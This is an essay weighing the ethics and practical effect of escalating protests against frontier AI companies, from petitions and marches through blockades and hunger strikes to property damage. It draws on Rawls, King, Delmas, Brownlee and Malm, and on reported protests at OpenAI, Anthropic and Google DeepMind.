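# The Ethics and Effectiveness of Escalating Protest Against Frontier AI Development

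## The protests against AI companies and what the protesters believe

Since 2023, activists in several countries have protested against the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because they believe those systems could kill everyone on Earth. Most of the protest has consisted of lawful petitions, pickets and marches. Some protesters have broken the law by blocking office doors, and a few have gone on hunger strike. The protests raise an old moral question about what people may do when they sincerely, and perhaps correctly, think that a disaster is coming and that the authorities will not stop it. They also raise the practical question of whether any of these tactics slows the companies down.

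### Three terms

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general AI models of their time and the companies that build them. Protesters have picketed OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. Because the frontier keeps moving, a demand to stop frontier development is mostly about models that do not exist yet.

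Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The protesters worry about whether people could control it. People would have to check and correct a system that was better than they were at planning, persuasion and programming, and nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems design and train their successors, with each generation doing research faster than the last. Anthropic says on its website that the process is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for," according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told the US financial regulator that its technology had passed a threshold that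 calls for precautions against self-improvement. Protesters care about recursive self-improvement more than about most technical milestones because it might turn today's systems into superintelligence before any legislature has time to act.

### The argument in four claims

The protesters argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk, that the risk is near, that the companies know of it, and that institutions are not acting. People accept different combinations of these claims, and each claim is open to a different objection.

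Protesters and their allies estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at anywhere from about one in ten to near certainty. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that Stop AI, a group that blocks doors, maintains that further development will cause human extinction. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) traces a London protest to a warning from an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected 800 million deaths, not counting future generations. The case for alarm therefore doesn't depend on the extreme estimates, but it does depend on the 10% estimate being well founded. These estimates are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, and nobody can check them against past records as an insurer can with fire risk.

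The timing of the danger is less settled than the slogans suggest. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported the September warnings as a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, whereas IBTimes UK gave a period of ten years. The difference matters a good deal for the ethics of protest, because someone who expects to have only four years may conclude that lobbying, voting and waiting for a treaty, which are feasible over ten years, would take too long. The shorter view is common among organisers. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, thinks that the window for slowing AI down is probably short and that more money would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months".

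The evidence that AI companies know of the risk comes largely from the companies themselves. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the documents for its first sale of shares to the public, warned that advanced AI systems could act on their own and "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies list dangers in such documents partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, and Pho treats the warning as part of the sales pitch, since a technology powerful enough to end the world might also be worth a trillion dollars. According to Davis, prominent accelerationists (people who want AI development to go faster) also accused Anthropic of being disingenuous about safety. It is harder to dismiss the public resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September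 2026, when he accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

The protesters also claim that institutions are failing. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, partly supports this claim. It reports that President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act, and a network of political funds with more than $100 million was ready to oppose candidates who wanted tighter rules. But the article also credits years of quiet work by insiders with real results, including a British government institute that tests the companies' models. Whether that record amounts to failure is a matter of judgement, and much of the moral argument depends on it.

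Not everyone at these protests holds all four beliefs, or any of them. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call for a London march in December 2026, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organisers' page for an American protest in October 2026, lists partners that include a nurses' union, the Women's March and several climate groups. Crowd sizes are therefore a poor guide to how many people think AI may kill them. Someone who marches because of data centres has not necessarily accepted the premise that might excuse more drastic tactics.

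### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two groups represent the main split over tactics. Joep Meindertsma founded one of them, PauseAI, in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants a formal moratorium on advanced AI systems until verifiable safety measures and democratic controls are in place, and it bars its members from any illegal activity. Longterm Wiki, a volunteer-style reference site whose figures deserve some caution, credits it with 16 national chapters and about $715,000 raised by December 2025. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. A volunteer who commented on *Overview AI safety outreach grassroots orgs*, a guide to such groups, wrote that PauseAI US has connections in Washington and directs more of its protests at the companies, and that neither organisation has more than a few paid staff.

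PauseAI expects protest to work by influencing governments. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the organisation argues that a civic movement makes efforts to govern AI more likely to succeed. On that theory, the movement's size and respectability matter a lot, and arrests could reduce both.

Stop AI emerged in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, with Guido Reichstadter among its founders. Matthew Hall, its interim leader in late 2025, described it to Levy as "a nonviolent activist group" that wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence. A pause, by contrast, would end once its conditions were met. The group acts in small numbers, breaks the law openly and accepts arrest. Its organisers refuse to work with anyone who plans violence. Reichstadter, who has children and believes their lives are at stake, told Levy of being willing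 to do "whatever it nonviolently takes".

Both groups protest, whereas for years people worried about AI mostly took jobs inside the companies, advised governments or wrote papers. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, once explained the small turnout at its protests by saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer.

### From two people to a thousand

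PauseAI's first British protest took place outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Joseph Miller told Foot that he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, were the only people there.

Protesters began breaking the law the next year in San Francisco. Stop AI announced a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance for 21 October 2024 and continued to blockade the company's offices until February 2025. In one action, three members chained themselves to the doors to keep employees from getting to work, and the arrests led to a criminal trial. Protesters turned to hunger strikes in September 2025, when Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days and Michael Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London for about a week. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a Stop AI activist, and both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned violence. The home of Sam Altman,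 OpenAI's chief executive, was attacked in April 2026.

On 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind a banner reading "Stop the AI race". Hunter photographed the march for *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026). After Coxon's resignation in September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, and its supporters demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September. On 20 October, activists rallied outside OpenAI as part of the national walkout. They called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to write new rules, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

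Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest IPO on record. That day more than 100 people, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, many of them to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Others protested in New York. By mid-afternoon, police in San Francisco had arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors to the lobby. Pho reported that, according to a police lieutenant, all four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free.

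Two days later, about 1,000 people attended what PauseAI described as its largest rally so far. On 23 November, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside Anthropic. The strike's first demand was an end to self-improvement work. It was in its tenth day when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) covered it on 2 December. On 5 December, hundreds of people marched through London to Downing Street with Pull The Plug and the environmental group Extinction Rebellion. Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

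### Escalation and the ladder of tactics

Escalation is a move to tactics that are more illegal, disruptive, risky or harmful than those a movement used before. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, an activist's essay, gives the usual account of why it happens: researchers and campaigners warn of the danger, powerful interests ignore them, the campaigners demonstrate, and when demonstrations have too little effect, they turn to direct action such as sit-ins and blockades. Trazzi applied the same reasoning to personal experience, telling Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had shown that a single day outside an office puts no pressure on a company, and that pressure comes from returning every day and "actually being annoying".

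Activists often picture their options as a ladder. *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action*, an essay by another activist, lists tactics ranging from pickets and marches through roadblocks and occupations to vandalism, and takes most of them from the British climate movement. The version below has six rungs.

| Tactic | Legality | Who bears the cost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Lawful | Almost nobody | Yes |
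| March | Lawful in most democracies, often with notice or a permit | Marchers, police, delayed traffic | It ends the same day |
| Hunger strike | Usually lawful | The striker | Early on; lasting injury and death cannot |
| Blockade | Unlawful, typically as trespass or obstruction | Staff and visitors; protesters who face arrest | The entrance reopens, though a conviction may last |
| Property damage | Unlawful | Owners and insurers; bystanders if it goes wrong | Usually, for money |
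| Violence | Unlawful, with the heaviest penalties | The people it injures or threatens | Often not, and never after a death |

The order of tactics on the ladder is disputed. The hunger strike sits below the blockade because it breaks no law and keeps nobody from work. Yet a hunger striker who persists may die, while the four people whom police arrested at Anthropic's doors faced a ticket. Ranking tactics by the worst likely outcome for anyone would put the hunger strike above the blockade and probably above most property damage. The hunger strike would drop close to the petition if tactics were ranked by what protesters impose on people who never agreed to it, unless one counts the distress of those who have to watch. "Escalation" can refer to any of these scales, so two people who argue over whether a protest has escalated may have different ones in mind.

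The protests also haven't moved steadily from milder to more confrontational tactics. A handful of people were blockading OpenAI in 2024, well before the protests could draw large crowds, and the big growth of 2026 has been in lawful marches. Mills describes the London march as part of a sequence of "escalating civil society actions", but attendance had grown while the tactic remained the same.

Pho's December article points to a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. Advocates can be convinced of the danger and still think it wrong to lock strangers out of their workplace, or expect that a blockade would only win sympathy for the company and give the movement a bad name, so the gap doesn't show that they doubt their own warnings.

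## Civil disobedience, uncivil disobedience and property damage

Philosophers have mostly discussed the ethics of locking people out of their workplace for a good cause as a question of civil disobedience. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change the law or the government's policies. Nearly everyone writing on the subject since has either used or attacked this definition.

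### What each part of the definition is for

Rawls limited his account of civil disobedience to nearly just democracies, where the protester accepts the constitution but believes that the majority has done a serious wrong. The protester's duty to comply with a legitimate majority's decisions then conflicts with the duty to oppose injustice. Civil disobedience is a way to break a law while still showing respect for law in general.

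For Rawls, civil disobedience is public because it is a way of addressing the majority. He compares it to a speech, given openly and with fair notice. It is nonviolent partly for the same reason, since an act likely to injure people is a threat rather than an appeal. Nonviolence also shows that the protesters still respect the legal system, even though they have broken one of its laws. Rawls does not base his argument on pacifism, and he allows that people may consider forceful resistance later if the appeal fails.

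"Conscientious" separates protesters from ordinary offenders, who break the law for their own benefit. "Political" means that protesters must appeal to principles of justice their fellow citizens already share, so neither religious conviction nor self-interest can be the sole ground. Someone who blocked a laboratory only because they believed God forbids thinking machines might be sincere, but would give an atheist no reason to reconsider.

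Finally, the protesters accept the legal consequences. Rawls thinks it is hard to convince others that one acted from conscience, and protesters who wait for the police have at least accepted some hardship to support that claim. They can accept the penalty without agreeing that they deserve it, and they may still contest the charge in court.

The four people police arrested at Anthropic's lobby doors in November 2026 come close to meeting this definition. They acted in daylight, on a day when reporters were watching the building, and stayed until the police took them away. But a ticket and a court date are a light penalty, and if accepting a penalty is evidence of conviction, a light one is weaker evidence than a harsh one. The Freedom Riders, who rode racially integrated buses through the American South in 1961, faced far worse. Delmas (2018) recounts in *A Duty to Resist* that mobs beat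 them nearly to death, and that a Mississippi judge sent protesters to jail for ninety days when they refused to pay $200 fines.

Martin Luther King Jr.'s *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) gives the classic defence of accepting punishment. He was replying to eight clergymen who had called the campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, unwise and untimely, and who were anxious about his willingness to break laws. King himself asked how he could urge people to obey the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools, which white segregationists were defying, while breaking other laws.

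King answers partly that a law is unjust if it degrades people, if a majority imposes it on a minority but doesn't follow it, or if the minority had no vote in making it. He also answers that people should break an unjust law "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty", to rouse the conscience of the community, rather than evade and defy the law as segregationists did. Volunteers in Birmingham attended workshops where they asked themselves whether they could endure jail and take blows without hitting back.

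Later writers have objected to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, by Candice Delmas and Kimberley Brownlee, who are both parties to the dispute, collects the objections. The historian Howard Zinn held that if the disobedience was right, the punishment is wrong, and people may keep protesting against it. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt pointed out that a convicted protester may be less able to help others later. Nor can anyone reasonably expect protesters to volunteer for very long sentences. These are fair objections to requiring protesters to welcome whatever sentence a court gives them. They are much weaker objections to requiring only that protesters submit to arrest and prosecution, as Delmas still does for civil disobedience.

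### Protest against a company, by way of trespass

AI protest doesn't fit Rawls's account of civil disobedience neatly, partly because its target is a company. His protester addresses the majority about something its government has done, but no majority voted for Anthropic's research programme. According to Brownlee's earlier solo entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Civil Disobedience* (2007), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz excluded protest against private bodies, such as banks and trade unions, from civil disobedience. Brownlee replies that a protest against a private decision can also be a protest against the legal system that permits it.

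That reply fits most AI protests well. Governments would have to enforce a moratorium, a freeze or a ban on superintelligence across the industry, and a company's front door is a good place to ask for one. The reply fits a blockade poorly if the protesters' only aim is to make one company stop. King's Birmingham campaign combined the two, appealing to the country's conscience while also putting pressure on local merchants who had promised to take down humiliating racial signs and then left them up.

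The other complication is that the disobedience is indirect. Rosa Parks broke the bus ordinance she objected to, which philosophers call direct disobedience, whereas the people who block OpenAI's doors break trespass laws they don't object to. Rawls allows indirect disobedience, and gives trespass as an example of a law that people may break to present their case. Direct disobedience is not always an option, since nobody should commit treason to protest against a harsh treason statute, and some policies, such as foreign policy, leave citizens nothing to disobey. AI protesters are in the second position because no law orders anyone to build superintelligence, and they object largely to the absence of a law.

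Indirect disobedience does have a cost in clarity. A Black woman in a seat reserved for whites makes the injustice of the rule visible to anyone on the bus, while a person sitting in front of a glass door needs a banner. King's account of unjust laws doesn't help much either, because trespass law is fair. King did allow that a law can be just on its face and unjust in its application, and gave the example of a parade permit that officials used to preserve segregation and prevent protest. Trespass law would be like that if the authorities used it to silence critics of AI, but the critics can and do march in the street outside. (Courts have their own reasons for treating indirect disobedience less kindly, which matter for the necessity defence.)

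A deeper problem is that Rawls prefers to reserve civil disobedience for "substantial and clear injustice", above all the denial of basic liberties such as the right to vote, hold office or practise a religion, because everyone can see these wrongs without studying their effects. He would normally leave economic policy to ordinary politics, because judging it takes "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and a lot of statistics, on which reasonable people differ. Forecasts of human extinction depend on speculative beliefs far more than judgements of tax policy do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly objected to anti-nuclear disobedience because it depended on judgements of policy, but Robert Goodin answered that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrary.

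Protesters can make a stronger case by objecting that a few companies are exposing eight billion people to a risk of death without asking them, rather than by predicting that AI will kill everyone. This complaint about justice appeals to a principle that most people share, and it would hold at a risk of 1% as well as at 99%. It is a better argument than the forecast, but it still needs some estimate of the risk. Every driver also exposes other people to some risk of death without asking them, and few people think that justifies a blockade. How large the risk from AI is, and whether the benefits justify it, remain in dispute.

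Rawls sets two further conditions. People must first try normal political appeals in good faith, and whether this condition is met depends on whether institutions have failed. They must also consider everyone else with an equally good claim. If Stop AI may block a door, so may any other group whose grievance is as serious and whose appeals have also failed, and if enough groups did so, the public could not hear any of them. Rawls suggests that such groups coordinate, which seems optimistic. Still, considering others' equal claims is a useful check on anyone who finds their own emergency uniquely compelling.

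### Whether protesters have a right to disobey

Raz argued that whether people have a right to civil disobedience depends on the kind of state they live in. Such a right, like the right to free speech, would protect people even when they use it badly, so it would cover disobedience for a mistaken cause. Citizens of an illiberal state have this right because the state denies them part of their right to participate in politics, and they may exercise that part anyway. A liberal state protects political participation by law, so its citizens' right to participate doesn't entitle them to break the law. Individual acts of disobedience can still be justified in a liberal state, but only on their merits.

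If Raz is right, a member of Stop AI in San Francisco has no general right to block a door in protest, and can defend doing so only if the danger from AI is real and the blockade is a sensible response to it.

Lefkowitz (2007) disputes this. Democracies have to cut debates short to decide anything, and the losing side might have won with more time or money. He argues that nobody's political influence should depend on that kind of luck, so people keep a right to contest a decision after it is made, including through suitably restrained civil disobedience. He concludes that citizens of a liberal democracy must either obey the law or disobey it publicly. The point about money has some force here, because political funds are ready to oppose candidates who want tighter AI rules. But Lefkowitz defends a right to keep arguing, which isn't enough to justify trying to shut a company down.

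In *Features of a paradigm case of civil disobedience*, Brownlee identifies conscientiousness and communication as central features. Brownlee connects them by arguing that people show they hold a value seriously when they are willing to condemn and dissociate themselves from decisions that violate it. Brownlee compares this with lawful punishment, by which a state condemns what an offender has done and tries to prevent more of it. In later work, Brownlee argues that this kind of sincere conviction grounds a right to civil disobedience, including in liberal states.

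One objection is that sincerity is a poor guide to truth. People who trespass at abortion clinics are often sincere, and so are many who refuse vaccines for their children. Brownlee can accept this, because a right to object gives courts a reason for leniency without proving the objector correct. This helps AI protesters only in a limited way, since it would protect them equally if their fears turned out to be unfounded.

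Robin Celikates, a political philosopher, widens the definition much further. Robert Jubb's *Disaggregating Political Authority* quotes Celikates's description of disobedience as "an expression of a democratic practice of collective self-determination". On this view, citizens practise democracy between elections as well as at them, and formal institutions often keep issues off the agenda or respond mainly to the powerful. Disobedience is therefore a form of political participation and needn't be polite. Celikates also distrusts the word "violent", which officials can use to discredit groups they dislike. The resulting definition of civil disobedience includes massive disruption, destruction of property and restrained force in self-defence, and excludes only something like paramilitary combat.

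Celikates has a point about labels, since police do sometimes declare a peaceful crowd a riot. But Brownlee warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if one term covers nearly all principled lawbreaking, claims about how defensible it is become weaker, and the authorities can more easily lump all illegal protest together. The wide definition also fits these protests poorly. Tens of thousands of people who bring a city to a halt might plausibly be exercising collective self-determination, but three people on a chain are too few to be the collective.

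### Uncivil disobedience

Delmas thinks stretching the word "civil" is a mistake, and that lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive is uncivil but sometimes right. People who hid runaway slaves, for example, had to act in secret because giving notice would have alerted the slave catchers. Edward Snowden's leak of documents about American mass surveillance to the press is a more recent example, although some philosophers consider it civil because he later took responsibility for it.

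Philosophers have mostly based the duty to obey the law on one of four principles: a natural duty to support justice, fairness towards those who share the burdens of social life, a Samaritan duty to rescue people in danger, or the obligations of membership in a political community. Delmas argues that each principle supports obedience only when obeying the law serves that principle. When institutions do serious wrong, the same principle can call for resistance, and when civil methods are inadequate, uncivil ones may be permissible or even required.

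AI protesters would most naturally invoke the Samaritan duty. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes it as a duty to help others who are in evident danger of severe harm, provided that helping isn't needlessly or excessively risky for the rescuer. A drowning child is in evident danger, but protesters and their critics disagree about whether the next generation of AI models puts eight billion people in evident danger. The duty can't settle that disagreement, because it applies only when the danger is already plain.

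Accepting the principle also wouldn't commit anyone to a blockade. Delmas describes the duty to resist as general and imperfect, meaning people may choose when and how to fulfil it. The duty rules out doing nothing but doesn't demand heroic sacrifice. Someone who believed all four of the protesters' claims could fulfil it by giving money to PauseAI.

Critics dispute Delmas's derivation as well as its results. *Getting the duty to resist right* (2023) objects to deriving a duty to disobey from the principles that support a duty to obey. One gap is that even if a law's injustice removes the duty to obey it, it follows only that one may disobey. To establish a duty to disobey, Delmas needs the principles themselves to require action against injustice, and some people who accept them as reasons to obey will deny that they do.

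*Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises the further question of who may start resistance on behalf of others. The victims suffer much of the harm if resistance goes wrong, so their consent matters. The review gives the example of the Provisional IRA, which claimed to fight for Northern Ireland's nationalists while most nationalist voters supported a nonviolent party. AI protesters act for a much larger group, since everyone alive is a potential victim, including people who look forward to what AI might do for medicine and the staff of the companies being protested.

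Uncivil protest can be less harmful than civil protest. Delmas classes leaks as uncivil because the leaker acts covertly. But if an employee secretly copied a company's alarming safety tests and gave them to a newspaper, the leak need not hurt any bystander and would inform the public about the issue in dispute. An open, peaceful blockade is more civil but interferes with more people.

### Persuasion and coercion at the door

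Rawls wrote that civil disobedience "may warn and admonish" but "is not itself a threat", and distinguished it from "militant action and obstruction". Blocking a door is obstruction, so whether it counts as civil disobedience depends largely on whether the protesters mean to persuade people or to force them.

Guy Aitchison, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as any interference in another's choices that aims to compel them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Persuasion means engaging people in dialogue to try to change their minds. Lefkowitz and Brownlee confine civil disobedience to persuasion, but King did not. He timed the Birmingham campaign for Easter, the main shopping season after Christmas, so that a boycott would hurt the merchants, and wrote that direct action should produce a crisis severe enough to "open the door to negotiation". In a later book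 he wrote approvingly of "nonviolent coercion". Even so, the merchants could relieve the pressure by negotiating, which would still have given them a say in the outcome.

Two useful questions about any blockade are what the company would have to do to end it and whether the protest would still serve a purpose if staff found another way in.

When protesters block a company's door for an hour and then leave, they are mainly using persuasion, with a little coercion of the staff. The company only has to wait, and the protesters would still have made their case to the cameras if every employee had got in by the back entrance. Some employees lose an hour, as drivers do when a march goes past. Rawls could tolerate this, though he warned that any interference with other people's liberties tends to obscure the protesters' appeal.

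Chaining a door is a harder case. Chains like those that Stop AI's members used at OpenAI's doors make the obstruction harder to clear, and the obstruction coerces employees while it lasts. But the chains also show the protesters' commitment, since a chained person can't leave when the police arrive, and the obstruction ends without any concession from the company. Whatever the cause, it is wrong to chain a building's only exit, because doing so risks the lives of people inside who haven't consented.

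A blockade meant to last until the company stops its work is coercive in purpose. It fails by the protesters' own standard if staff get in, and the company can end it only by giving up the disputed work. Stop AI came close to this in 2024, when it announced that its members would return to OpenAI's gate after each arrest until the authorities kept them in custody. The actual coercion was slight, because a handful of people whom the police can remove the same day have little power to compel a large company. The aim is still open to a democratic objection, since success would have meant that a few people closed a lawful business on their own judgement. That objection needs fuller treatment than Rawls's definition can give it.

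Coercion isn't always wrong. Strikes and boycotts coerce employers and shops, and most democracies permit them. But strikers withhold their own labour and boycotters their own money, while blockaders withhold access to something that belongs to other people, so they need a further justification. The best available to them is the defence of others. Nobody thinks that one must win an argument with a drunk driver before taking away the car keys. The comparison works because drunkenness is easy to establish, the danger is minutes away, and taking the keys removes it. A blockader has to claim something similar for AI, and the last of the three claims is the weakest, because the company's work can resume when the door opens and its rivals' work never stopped. (Whether the blockade also turns the public against the cause is an empirical matter.)

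### Whether property damage is violence

Authorities, many scholars and much of the public count any damage to property as violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for this view, both of which go back to John Locke. One is that property is an extension of its owner. The other is that people who attack property are likely to attack its owner next. Locke argued that one may even kill a thief who has hurt nobody, because nobody can know what the thief would do with more power.

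A strict reading of this would group very different acts together. Burning one's own draft card to protest a war has little in common with burning a cross to terrify a Black family. In 2016 a janitor at Yale University smashed a stained-glass window depicting enslaved people in a cotton field, and hardly anyone would judge him as they would a looter who smashed a shop window.

Activists worried about AI who prefer the broad definition, which Stop AI also uses, have more practical reasons for counting property damage as violence. Many people already use the word that way, and a movement that looks violent can't change that impression by arguing about definitions. The law often lets owners use proportionate force to defend their property, so an attack on property can turn into a fight between people. Some attacks on property, especially arson, are also hard to carry out without endangering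 somebody.

All of these are good reasons for a movement to leave property alone. They are weaker reasons to call the damage violence, because they concern what might follow from the act. A blockade can also end in a scuffle, and few people would call graffiti violent. Raz observed that a legal strike by ambulance workers may do far more harm than minor vandalism. It is clearer to keep "violence" for force that injures or threatens people and to treat property damage as a separate category, as the political scientist Gene Sharp and Delmas do. One can then ask what was damaged, why, and at whose risk before judging the act.

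Some property damage meets most of Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience. Pacifists have hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads and then waited for the police. The damage was minor compared with the destruction the weapons were built to cause, and its connection to the protesters' message was obvious. Some philosophers count such acts as nonviolent civil disobedience. Sabotage differs because the saboteur wants the damage itself to stop something and usually wants to get away.

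### The case for sabotage and the case against

The Swedish scholar Andreas Malm made the best-known recent argument for sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). Malm argues that governments keep permitting new fossil-fuel projects despite knowing the harm they will cause, and that decades of peaceful climate protest haven't stopped them. The movements that climate activists cite as models of nonviolence, such as the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement, had militant wings, and Malm thinks the militants helped. He concludes that part of the climate movement should damage the property that produces emissions, to deter investors and push states to act. He accepts that this is violence of a sort but considers it different in kind from violence against people, which he rejects as a tactic for the climate movement.

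Malm's argument is weakest where it infers that sabotage is promising because peaceful protest has failed. That failure is no evidence that sabotage will work, and both may fail. Malm uses his reading of history to support the inference, so much of his argument depends on whether militant wings helped past movements, which research on radical flanks has tried to measure.

Readers who accept Malm's argument about the climate should still hesitate to apply it to AI. Scientists have measured the warming that fossil fuels cause, whereas an AI catastrophe is a forecast. Climate damage also comes in degrees, so each tonne of carbon left in the ground does a little good even if every other campaign fails. Extinction is all or nothing, and delaying an AI company by a month helps only if somebody uses the time, for instance to pass a law. Officials may be less willing to do that for a movement that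 damages property.

Philosophers have since tried to give climate sabotage a stronger justification. Alexander Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, treats it as a case of defending other people. If one may use force to protect a stranger from an unjust threat, then damaging property to protect strangers ought to be easier to justify, provided that the damage is effective and proportionate. Arridge claims only that this is a reason in favour of sabotage, which other considerations may outweigh. Ten-Herng Lai and Chong-Ming Lim, in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience* (2023), consider who bears the burdens of protest. A roadblock burdens ordinary commuters, while sabotage can burden those responsible for the harm, so the uncivil act may be fairer in that respect.

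This second argument, though ingenious, gives AI protesters little reason to escalate. It relies on a contrast with protests that burden random people, and a sit-in at an AI company's entrance already burdens mainly the company and its staff. Arridge's argument is the one that matters here, and it depends on its two conditions.

Sabotage can harm bystanders. A saboteur may believe a building is empty when a cleaner or guard is inside, and firefighters have to enter a burning building even if it is empty. People who rely on a damaged system may also suffer, though they had no part in the dispute. Bystanders are not liable to harm in the way that an attacker is, so a saboteur can't justify the risk to them as self-defence or the defence of others. The saboteur would have to show that the good achieved far outweighs that risk.

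Secrecy makes such judgements worse. An open protester who goes too far has to answer for it, and colleagues can object beforehand. Members of a covert group can't easily consult anyone who might tell them they are mistaken. The wider movement can't enforce limits on people it doesn't know, or stop an imitator with fewer scruples from treating property damage as a step towards harming people. Secrecy was indispensable to those who hid fugitive slaves, as Delmas argues, but they were protecting particular people from an obvious wrong, and their success didn't depend on a contested theory about the future.

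To meet the proportionality condition, a saboteur needs evidence that the damage would make extinction less likely, and can't rely only on how bad extinction would be. With eight billion people alive, an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and almost any property damage seems trivial by comparison. But the same arithmetic would excuse nearly anything, which is a reason to distrust it. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even tell whether the act would raise or lower the risk. Sabotage could make companies more secretive, or make officials less willing to listen to the people warning them. If that raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, 8,000 more people would die in expectation.

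## Whether institutions have failed, and who may decide that they have

Sabotage is an extreme case, but even an hour's sit-in at an AI company's door usually breaks the law and needs a justification. Most protesters who break the law rely on some version of this argument:

1. Imposing a serious risk of death on people without their consent wrongs them.
2. Companies that develop frontier AI impose such a risk on everyone.
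3. People have tried lawful ways to stop them, and these have failed or are too slow.
4. So people may break the law to stop them.

Critics can dispute every step. They can dispute the last because being right about a danger doesn't by itself give a small group the authority to act for everyone else.

### Risk without consent

Suppose someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. If the gun doesn't fire, the stranger is unhurt and may never find out, yet almost everyone would agree that the gunman wronged the stranger. Imposing a risk can therefore be wrong even when no harm follows.

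Consent can't be required for every risk, though, or nobody could drive. A defender of the premise can reply that people put up with everyday risks on the condition that the risks are small, the law limits them, and insurers pay when something goes wrong.

Frontier AI doesn't meet those terms if the protesters' estimates are anywhere near right. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, out of a population of about 340 million, so an American's chance of dying that way over ten years is about one in 850. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would be about 85 times as high. Even if that estimate were 80 times too high, AI would be about as likely to kill an American as traffic is. Insurance may not be available either. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed against five AI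 companies in November 2026, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

A better objection is that many of the people at risk also stand to gain. Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lost his father to an illness that became curable a few years later. A dying patient might accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. Because people may choose differently, they should still be asked, just as a surgeon needs consent even for an operation that will probably help. Nobody can ask eight billion people individually, so the nearest substitute is a decision by institutions that answer to the people at risk. The premise is therefore most plausible as the claim that companies wrong people by exposing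 them to a serious risk that neither they nor any accountable body has agreed to.

Rawls might still hesitate, because he preferred to reserve civil disobedience for clear violations of basic liberties. His list of those liberties includes freedom of the person, and someone who is killed loses all of them. But the anti-nuclear protests that Dworkin criticised raised a similar problem. In the 1980s, protesters broke the law to oppose American nuclear missiles in Europe, which they believed endangered millions of lives. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits (2005), in *Democratic Disobedience*, argues that even a reckless deployment "probably falls within the scope of a democratic government's political authority", which makes it hard to justify the protests as a defence of basic rights.

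AI protesters have a stronger case than the missile protesters in one respect, because private companies chose to build frontier AI and governments let them, whereas elected governments chose to deploy the missiles. Rawls's restriction may also be too narrow. Brownlee's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists security and transparency among the other values that could reasonably move people to civil disobedience.

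### A danger that experts dispute

Well-informed people still disagree about whether AI companies impose a risk this large. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), called AI transformative but argued that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that this ends in superintelligence.

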